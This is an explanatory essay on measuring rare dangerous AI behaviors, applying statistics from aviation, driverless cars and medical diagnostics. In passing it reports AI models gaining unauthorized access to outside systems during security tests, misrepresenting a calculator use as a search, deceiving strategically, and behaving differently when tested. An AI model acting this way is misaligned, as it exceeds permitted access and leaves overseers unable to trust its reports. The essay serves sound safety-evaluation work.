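# Validating AI Behavior When Real Cases Are Almost Nonexistent

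## The problem of testing for a behavior that is almost never seen

Developers test an AI model before releasing it to find out how it will behave in use. Some of the behaviors that matter most for safety, such as helping a user make a weapon or sabotaging the people who supervise the model, may be so rare that a test contains no examples of them. People working in medicine, rare-event forecasting and safety engineering have faced this problem for decades and have developed several ways to estimate performance from few or no cases.

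Suppose that a chatbot shows a dangerous behavior once in every million conversations. If its developer tests it on 10,000 conversations, there is a 99% chance that the behavior never appears. Once released, the chatbot handles a billion conversations a day and shows the behavior about 1,000 times daily. Even a well-run test can miss a behavior that occurs this often in use, because a single day of use includes 100,000 times as many conversations as the test.

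Numbers of this size are realistic. By mid-2025, people were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI counted more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Smaller services have the problem too. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, a service that receives a million queries a day will produce one harmful output a day on average.

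Making a model safer makes its remaining failures harder to measure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that freshly trained language models tend to produce undesirable outputs frequently, and that later training makes these outputs improbable without eliminating them. The remaining undesirable outputs are almost impossible to observe in testing but appear regularly in public use. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues that the failures that decide whether a system is safe to release are often too rare to appear in any test set of practical size.

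### Rate, detection and labeling

Three questions arise about a behavior of this kind, and evidence that answers one of them may be worthless for the others.

- Rate: how often does the model show the behavior in use?
- Detection: when the model does show it, would a detector catch it?
- Labeling: are the examples that people have labeled as the behavior really instances of it?

A developer can have an excellent detector and still not know how often the target behavior occurs, because nobody has run the detector on representative conversations. A published rate is usually a count of what a detector flagged, so it includes that detector's errors. Detectors and rates both depend on labels, because measuring a detector's accuracy requires ground-truth cases, which are examples known with confidence to be, or not to be, the target behavior.

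*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI faced all three questions when it measured how ChatGPT handles users in mental distress. The rare events included both user messages and model replies, but the difficulties are the same. On rate, OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warned that small differences in measurement could change such figures considerably. On detection, it accepted some false alarms in order to find a useful share of the real cases. On labeling, it asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, and they agreed with one another between 71% and 77% of the time. That is less agreement than it sounds, since two raters who each toss a coin agree half the time. OpenAI also reported that clinicians counted 39% fewer undesired replies from a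 new model than from an older one in difficult conversations about mental health. Such a comparison can still be informative, but it depends on judgments about which clinicians often disagree.

### Few inputs, few outputs, or no confirmed instance

A behavior can be rare because few inputs trigger it. It can also be rare because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so that the same input produces the behavior in only a few of many sampled outputs. The probability that one fixed input makes the model show the behavior is the elicitation probability, written *p*(*x*) for an input *x*. The overall rate is the average of these probabilities over the inputs that the model receives:

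rate = sum over all inputs *x* of [share of use made up by *x*] × *p*(*x*)

An overall rate of one in a million can arise in different ways. One input in a million might trigger the behavior every time, or every input might trigger it once in a million tries. In the first case, sampling an ordinary input repeatedly won't reveal the behavior, so the tester needs a wider range of inputs. In the second, the tester can use any input but needs more samples.

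Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately made dangerous inputs rare in an experiment. They gave a language model a one-word password and told it never to reveal the word. Most of their prompts were harmless and would not have exposed the danger however often they were repeated, but a small share were optimized to extract the password. They set that share so that a small test set would usually contain no such prompts, while the much larger set standing in for real use would contain about three.

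Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse, without trying to bypass their safeguards. When each model answered once, always choosing the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-answer test showed no difference in safety between the two models and missed most of the requests that could produce harm.

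For some behaviors, no confirmed instance exists. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that strategic deception, in which a model deliberately causes a false belief to achieve something, is one such behavior, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. More inputs and more samples help little here, because nobody can confidently say which outputs to count as deceptive.

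### Why most alarms are false when the behavior is rare

The standard terms for detection come from medicine. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the disease, event or behavior occurs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. Calculating any of these requires a reference standard, a procedure whose result is treated as the truth, such as a biopsy for a suspected tumor. In AI testing the detector is often a grader, a program (usually another language model) that labels outputs as showing the target behavior or not.

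If a behavior occurs in 1 in 100,000 conversations and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the expected results over ten million conversations, rounded, are as follows.

| | Behavior present | Behavior absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Grader does not flag it | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of 0.9%, or about 1 in 112. In general, with base rate *b*:

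positive predictive value = (*b* × sensitivity) / (*b* × sensitivity + (1 − *b*) × (1 − specificity))

Even perfect sensitivity in the grader would raise the share of alarms that are real only to just under 1%. For half the alarms to be real, specificity would have to rise to about 99.9991%, and a developer could confirm that only by testing the grader on an enormous number of known non-cases.

The same false alarms distort estimates of the rate. In the example, the grader flags about 0.1% of conversations, a hundred times the true share. A developer could subtract the expected false alarms, but if that expected number were off by just 1%, the error would be 100 conversations, more than all the true cases caught. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, used a version of GPT-5 to grade real and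 simulated ChatGPT conversations. It acknowledges that the rates it reports are outputs of fixed measurement procedures that may be imperfect. In real use of GPT-5.4, the grader found 35.2 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. A grader that wrongly flagged one innocent reply in 10,000 would have contributed 10 of those. This grader's false alarm rate was probably lower, since it flagged only 1.7 per 100,000 in the simulation made before release.

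False alarms also matter for the StrongREJECT result. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if every answer were harmless. Errors at that rate cannot explain everything Angell and colleagues found, because the grader flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests to one of their models, Olmo-3-7B. If false alarms were spread evenly across requests, the grader's false-alarm rate on that model's answers was at most about 2 in 100,000. The rate may have been higher for the other models.

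Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms, because they leave nothing to review. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for closer review, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The first stage looked only for signs of internet access, so four in 9.2 million is not a positive predictive value for misbehavior.

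Four in 481 million would not be a useful rate either. All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake, while the larger pool included training runs and many unrelated evaluations. A rate describes one operational profile, the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use, and it may not hold for another. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of severe overuse of computing resources for twelve models and found that it varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

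### The cost of counting

The most direct way to estimate a rate is naive sampling: run the unaltered system many times on representative inputs and count. If the true probability is *p* and the tester takes *n* independent samples, the expected count is *np*. The estimate (the count divided by *n*) has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Dividing this by *p* gives the relative error, which for small *p* is approximately

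relative error ≈ 1/√(*np*)

The relative precision of an estimated rate depends on the number of cases seen, not the number of samples taken. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 cases, and so about 100/*p* samples, where *p* is the rate of the behavior. For a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 outputs, that is 100,000 samples, which is feasible. At one in a million it is 100 million, and at one in a billion it is 100 billion, as many messages as ChatGPT received in 40 days in mid-2025. A relative error of 50% requires only four expected cases, but at one in a billion that is still four billion samples.

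*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats naive sampling as computationally infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. A large developer can still sample enough to measure rates near 1 in 100,000. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases, and it says the method cannot measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even if all 1.3 million samples had gone to one model, a behavior at that threshold would have appeared six or seven times, with a relative error of about 40%. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not have appeared at all. Finding no cases still puts an upper bound on the rate, but the bound is loose unless the sample is very large.

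Grading adds to the difficulty. At a true rate of one in a million, 100 million samples would contain the 100 cases that the formula requires, but a grader with 99.9% specificity would also produce about 100,000 false alarms. Developers routinely choose difficult prompts to produce failures much faster, but the resulting failure rate no longer describes ordinary use. OpenAI says this about its own mental health tests, for which it chose conversations likely to draw out bad replies.

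### Where other methods come from

Each of the older fields has worked around a different part of this problem. Medical researchers may have only a handful of confirmed patients when they evaluate a test for a disease, and sometimes no agreed reference standard, so their work bears mainly on detection and labeling. Forecasters fit models to records in which the event hardly ever occurs, and have had to learn how to score predictions that are nearly always "no". Safety engineers must judge aircraft, reactors and vehicles before serious accidents supply the data. According to Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles, so engineers turned to simulations that make dangerous situations more frequent. Statistical physicists developed similar techniques for molecular events too rare to wait for, and Dorman and colleagues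 have applied them to a small language model. All these methods rely on assumptions from their original fields, and some of those assumptions may fail for AI. For example, engineers can assume that a car's brakes work the same way on a test track as on the road, but a language model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

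## What a long run without failures can prove

The simplest evidence about a rare failure is a long run in which it never happens. Such a run limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but it cannot show that the rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, a tester looks for the value at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

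(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing the bound. Zero failures in 3,000 trials support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and a claim of one in a million needs about 3 million clean trials. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 50% confidence it becomes 0.7. With one failure, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

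The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand.

A developer who sees no dangerous behavior in 10,000 conversations can claim a rate below 3 in 10,000. At a billion conversations a day, that still allows for up to 300,000 cases daily. If the grader catches only a share *s* of cases, the rule limits *s* × *p*, where *p* is the true rate, so the bound on *p* after *n* conversations rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*sn*). Missing half the cases doubles the bound, and a grader that cannot recognize the behavior provides no bound.

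### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Civil aviation has one of the strictest reliability requirements. A failure that could bring down an aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) converts this requirement into a failure rate. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years fly about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each must occur no more than about once per billion flight hours.

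By the rule of three, showing that a system fails at most once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one copy of the system. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long a tester would wait to see the first failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

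Language models are easier to test in this respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A large developer could run three million test conversations, since OpenAI's simulation of deployment already used about 1.3 million. Three billion would be much harder to produce and grade.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

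Fleets have grown since then. Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026 (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). The company adds about 50 million miles each quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so it can now cover RAND's distance in under a year and a half. Those 271 million miles would support RAND's claim only if they included no deaths and the cars and their software had stayed the same throughout.

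Researchers can already measure more frequent events directly. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study that covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The robotaxis therefore had about 64 crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate with a relative error of about 12%.

### An even chance of surviving as long again

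A decision-maker may care less about the failure rate than about whether the system will fail during the next year. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) addressed this question with Bayesian statistics, which uses test results to update a prior (a probability distribution describing what someone believes before the test).

Suppose the tester knows nothing and uses a uniform prior, in which all values of *p* from 0 to 1 are equally likely. After *n* clean trials, the probability of *m* more clean trials is

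∫(1 − *p*)^(*n*+*m*) d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is only just above one half, so a million clean trials give about an even chance of surviving a million more. Littlewood and Strigini worked in hours instead of trials, used a slightly different prior meant to represent ignorance, and got exactly one half. On that basis, an even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion clean hours first.

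A stronger prior justifies more confidence in the system, but most of that confidence comes from the prior. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The assessor must essentially believe, before the test begins, that the system will run that long.

### Why better engineering did not close the gap

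Littlewood and Strigini looked for other evidence that could justify such a strong prior. One candidate was the reliability-growth model, which predicts a repaired program's reliability from the times between failures as programmers fix each fault. They found diminishing returns from testing and repair. In data from a command and control system, the ratio of total testing time to estimated mean time to failure was 22 after 40 failures and 70 after 130. Testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes another long run without failures.

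In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Redundancy works well against worn-out parts, so engineers tried running several independently written programs side by side. If their failures were independent, three programs that each fail on 1 input in 1,000 would all fail together once in a billion inputs. Experiments showed much smaller gains, because separate teams make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for every program. The same problem may arise when one language model checks another, particularly if both learned from similar data.

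A record of good engineering practice also provides less confidence than it seems to. If *n* earlier projects using a method all reached the required reliability, and the assessor has no other information, the probability that the next project will reach it is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, there is a 1 in 12 chance that the next project will fall short. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would help, but not enough. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that its software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for example, did not allow an assessor to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

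About twenty years after first submitting their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that its basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt had moved to the test environment and the "oracle", which decides whether each output is correct, as the grader does in AI testing. They were disappointed that the industry had collected so little evidence on whether its recommended practices worked. They held that the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and the evidence, and they rejected a common reading of their paper, that no one can ever validate software beyond some fixed figure such as 1 in 10,000. If they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim, and they saw advantages in estimating the probability that a system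 has no faults.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

One form of conservative Bayesian inference, a method developed largely at City, University of London, starts from that probability. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete prior. Picking a mathematically convenient distribution adds assumptions that nobody has checked. The method avoids this in four steps.

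1. State only the prior knowledge that the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure probability is zero.
2. Leave the rest open. The other 10% may lie on any failure probability above zero, in any pattern.
3. Update each possible prior with the test results.
4. Report the least favorable answer.

Suppose a system passes *n* trials, and the assessor wants the chance of at least one failure in the next *n*. If the failure probability is some value *q* above zero, the system passes the first *n* trials with probability *x* = (1 − *q*)^*n*. It passes them and then fails in the next *n* with probability *x*(1 − *x*). If the whole 10% lies on that one value, Bayes' theorem gives

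chance of failure = 0.1*x*(1 − *x*) / (0.9 + 0.1*x*)

Spreading the 10% over several values cannot give a worse answer than the worst single value, because the result is a weighted average of the answers for each value. The formula reaches its maximum at *x* ≈ 0.49, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.7/*n* per trial. The chance of a failure in the next *n* trials is then about 2.6%. The maximum falls there because a much less reliable system would probably have failed the test, and a much more reliable one would probably survive the next *n* trials too.

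The same calculation with other priors shows how much depends on the starting confidence.

| Prior confidence that the failure probability is zero | Worst-case chance of failure in *n* trials, before testing | Worst-case chance of failure in the next *n*, after *n* clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 52% |

These figures depend only on the ratio of future use to past testing, so they are the same after a hundred trials as after a hundred million. With the 90% prior, the worst-case risk is 6% over the next 5*n* trials and 9.5% over the next 100*n*. It never exceeds 10%, however long the system runs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method, deriving further worst-case probabilities of operating without failure.

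Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used the method to revisit RAND's calculation. Their assessor starts 90% confident that a driverless car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The worst prior puts the other 10% on a death rate only just above the human one, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

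Once deaths occur, the cautious prior requires many more miles than RAND's method. After 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues' assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 79 billion miles to claim a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion under RAND's method. Even if no deaths occur, an assessor who begins with confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human can never support a claim that it is 1,000 times safer, however many miles it drives.

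### Building confidence through limited early operation

Companies often release a product to a few users first and expand if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, worked out how much confidence a period without accidents justifies. With the 90% prior and a fleet of constant size, two months without an accident give at least 94% confidence in the next ten months. If a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet drives more each year, so one accident-free year covers about the next year and a half. A second identical factory that opens after five years cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 5.8.

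Use of an AI model may grow much faster than a fleet of cars. If use doubles every month, the same reasoning covers only about the next 2.6 months, however long the clean record is. A sudden full release is even harder to justify. Suppose a developer gives a model to 1% of its users for a month, sees no failure, and then releases it to everyone. Use the next month is 100 times that of the trial, so the worst-case risk of a failure in that month is 9.5%, barely below the 10% the developer started with.

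Bishop and colleagues recommend the method for systems that should never have an accident, or for the early life of systems that eventually will have one. A single accident completely undermines the argument. For AI models, the method is therefore better suited to a catastrophic behavior that should never occur than to one a developer expects to see occasionally among billions of conversations.

### Independent trials and representative use

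These calculations all assume independent trials with a constant failure probability. Kaur applied them to AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts for testing whether models produce harmful output. A clean result bounds the failure rate on such prompts at about 0.6%, which is informative about common failures. But suppose an assessor considers rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to about 44%. If the two rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it falls only to 49.9%.

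A tester can generate far more outputs, but they may not be independent. For example, 3 million outputs may come from only 3,000 prompts, each sampled 1,000 times. If an unusual kind of prompt triggers the behavior nearly every time, a test without failures shows only that such prompts make up less than about 1 in 1,000 of use. Testers who rewrite a few hundred templates have the same problem, because the rewritten prompts may all miss the same weakness.

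The prompts must also match the operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes this profile in its definition of reliability and notes that evaluation of language models still relies largely on benchmarks. The bound can be adjusted for a known shift in use. If no category of conversation grows to more than *c* times its share of the test, and the mix of conversations within each category stays the same, the overall failure rate is at most *c* times the original bound. A category that grows from 1% of the test to 10% of use can raise the bound tenfold. The test gives no bound for a category it left out, or for any category if the model behaves well only when it recognizes that it is being tested.

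### Users who search for failures

Some users deliberately look for weak points in an AI model, whereas the weather an aircraft meets doesn't depend on flaws in its software. A user who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, try again hundreds of times, and publish whatever works for others to copy. Failures then come in clusters, and the failure rate can jump overnight without any change to the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts failures in use by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries. It presents this as a first approximation that leaves out correlated, adaptive and adversarial behavior.

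One remedy is to count whole attacks instead of prompts. If 30 independent teams with similar skills, tools and time all fail to make a model misbehave, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about 10% on the chance that another such team will succeed. That limit is high, but it is more relevant than a result from a benchmark of ordinary prompts.

Kaur shows that a skilled attack can also provide much more evidence per attempt if it distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In an illustrative example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack is then as strong a sign of a safe model as about 4,400 benchmark prompts without a failure are of a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence about whether a model is safe. Any result applies only to attackers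 like those in the test, and new techniques may soon make it outdated.

### When the system changes

Developers also change their models. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Strigini (2025) pointed out that RAND's argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Under the industrial standard IEC 61508, a record of past operation likewise counts only for an identical system in identical conditions, so a model's clean record would no longer count after an update.

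Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too strict. Small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant. Their method lets an assessor use that record by stating a probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. This probability can be based on better development methods, the repair of known faults, an added safety monitor, or a move to less demanding conditions.

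Even slight doubt that a new version is as safe as the old one can greatly increase the testing it needs. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version of a car has just completed its 69 million clean miles. If the new version is certainly no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence that it is no worse, it needs about 19 million more clean miles. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The new version can need more miles than the old one did because the calculation gives it no strong prior of its own, only the weaker assumption that it is probably no worse.

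Under some assumptions, a longer clean record for the old version even lowers confidence in the new one, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini explain in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022). An assessor might know only that 80% of newer systems are at least as safe as older ones. The exceptions may be the cases where the older system was extraordinarily safe, and a very long clean record suggests this is one of them.

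The problem disappears if the new version is probably no worse than the old one, *however safe the old one was*. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call this unconditional improvement. Confidence in the new version then rises with the old version's record, but on the first day after the change, worst-case confidence rises only toward the probability that the change did no harm. If 1 update in 20 makes a system less safe, even an endless failure-free record for the old version cannot guarantee more than 95% confidence in the new one before it has a record of its own.

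For an AI model, adding a filter that can only block outputs comes closest to meeting this condition. Unless the filter has a fault of its own or changes how people use the model, every dangerous output that gets past it would also have occurred without it. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because it can change the model's response to any input. A developer would have to estimate how often past retraining made the target behavior more common, which is hard to measure when the behavior is rare.

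### Where the 90% could come from

These calculations depend heavily on the 90% prior, which is difficult to justify for a language model. Random sampling usually gives even very undesirable outputs some small probability, so a failure probability of exactly zero is implausible. Bishop and colleagues allow a very low failure probability instead of zero, provided it adds almost nothing to the risk over the period in question. For a billion future conversations, that probability would have to be far below one in a billion per conversation.

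A track record could in principle supply the prior. By the (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) formula, eight comparable models, all free of the behavior, would justify 90% confidence in the ninth. But showing that each of the eight was free of it would require an enormous number of clean conversations, and the models would have to be alike in the ways that matter. Experts could estimate the prior from their own judgment, but that estimate would also need support. Bishop and colleagues warn that expensively verified systems have gone into service with severe faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

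The prior is easier to defend for a simple safeguard outside the model, such as a permission check that stops an AI agent from making payments, because engineers can test and verify it thoroughly. Rushby describes how this helps when a complex system works alongside a simple monitor. An assessor can multiply the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor has any fault at all. If the model attempts a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks and there is a 1% chance that the permission check is faulty, the probability that a forbidden action gets through on a given task is at most one in a million. The assessor cannot simply multiply the two failure rates, because the system and the monitor may both fail on the same difficult inputs.

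This works only for behaviors that a simple rule can recognize. A rule can block a payment, but it cannot reliably detect deception or subtly harmful advice. The safeguard must also be in place, and in the Claude security incidents, isolation from the internet was missing.

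## Measuring a diagnostic test when few patients have the disease

Medical researchers measure a test's sensitivity on people who have the disease, and when the disease is rare, even a large study contains few of them. In *Practical recommendations for diagnostic accuracy studies in low prevalence situations*, Holtman, Berger and colleagues give the example of inflammatory bowel disease, which affects about 1% of children who see a family doctor with chronic stomach or bowel symptoms. A study of 6,146 such children would include about 61 with the disease. If a test detected 49 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 90%.

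The size of the study follows from a standard formula. For an expected sensitivity *s* and an interval that extends a distance *w* on each side of the estimate,

cases needed = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / *w*²

With *s* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.1, this gives about 61 cases, and at a base rate of 1% researchers must recruit about 100 children to find each one. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many children, about 24,600. Specificity is much easier to measure, because even the smaller study includes 6,085 children without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 95% to within about half a percentage point.

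If an AI behavior occurs once in a million conversations, finding 61 cases would take about 61 million conversations, all correctly labeled. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a detector that catches ten out of ten known cases may still miss as many as 26% of such cases, and showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss.

### Collecting cases and controls separately

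The cheapest way to get more cases is a case-control study. Researchers find people who already have a diagnosis, add a comparison group without the disease, and test everyone. A study with 100 cases needs only about 100 controls, instead of a cohort of 10,000.

The drawback is spectrum bias. People with an established diagnosis often have advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so the study overstates sensitivity. Healthy volunteers rarely have the other illnesses that cause false alarms, so the study also overstates specificity.

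Reviewers measure the exaggeration with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both errors in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)]

A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a diagnostic odds ratio of 36. A study that inflated this ratio fivefold could make the test appear to have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated performance about threefold. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* covered 487 studies and found a factor of 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls. The confidence interval for that factor ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the direction is plausible but the size is very uncertain.

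*Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reviews blood tests for a mosquito-borne virus. For one type of antibody test, case-control studies found a sensitivity of 93.1% and a specificity of 99.3%. The other studies, mostly closer to a cohort design, found 83.2% and 96.1%. If 1% of patients had the infection, the positive predictive value would be 57% with the case-control figures and 18% with the others. Differences between the tests and patients studied may explain some of that gap.

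The correction is to use a nested case-control study, which draws cases and controls from the same group of patients with suspected disease. In a European study of adults with acute cough, for example, researchers took blood from patients at the start and later measured one protein in 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without. Because they knew how many patients in the full cohort did and did not have pneumonia, they could also calculate predictive values. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* repeatedly sampled patients from a cohort with suspected blood clots. The estimates, averaged over 100 simulations, were close to those from the whole cohort.

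A nested study reduces the number of people who take the new test, but everyone in the cohort still needs the reference standard. With AI models, the reference standard usually takes more work than the new test. Running a detector on another conversation takes little compute, but establishing what the model really did can take an expert hours. For diseases that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the patients tested, Holtman and colleagues consider the ordinary case-control study the only practical design, apart from using routine medical records on millions of patients. AI developers have records on that scale, but nearly all are unlabeled.

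### Enriching the test set

Researchers can also recruit more heavily from groups in which the disease is common. In a study of an age-related eye disease, for instance, they could include extra older patients and then weight the results to match the whole population.

The bias here comes from differences between the groups. Suppose 10% of patients are at high risk, and 5% of these high-risk patients have the disease, compared with 0.5% of the remaining patients. A study that tests 1,000 people from each group finds about 50 high-risk cases and 5 low-risk ones. If the test detects 90% of the high-risk cases and 60% of the low-risk ones, the study's raw sensitivity is 87%. In the whole population, nearly half of all cases come from the low-risk group because it is much larger, and the true sensitivity is 76%. Weighting corrects this on average, but the low-risk figure is then based on three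 detections out of five, which is consistent with a true value anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

Hand-picking patients may also make a test look more accurate than it is. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* found that diagnostic odds ratios were 1.5 times as high (confidence interval 1.0 to 2.1) in studies that did not include patients consecutively as in studies that did.

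An enriched set also inflates the positive predictive value. Only 0.9% of the grader's alarms in the earlier example were real, but 99.9% would be real on a test set in which half the conversations show the target behavior. Developers therefore have to recalculate the value for the real base rate and make a similar correction to predicted probabilities.

### Checking every alarm but few of the negatives

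When the reference standard is expensive or invasive, researchers can apply the new test to everyone, then verify all the positives but only a random sample of the negatives. This two-phase design suits AI monitoring because reviewers already look mainly at what a detector flags.

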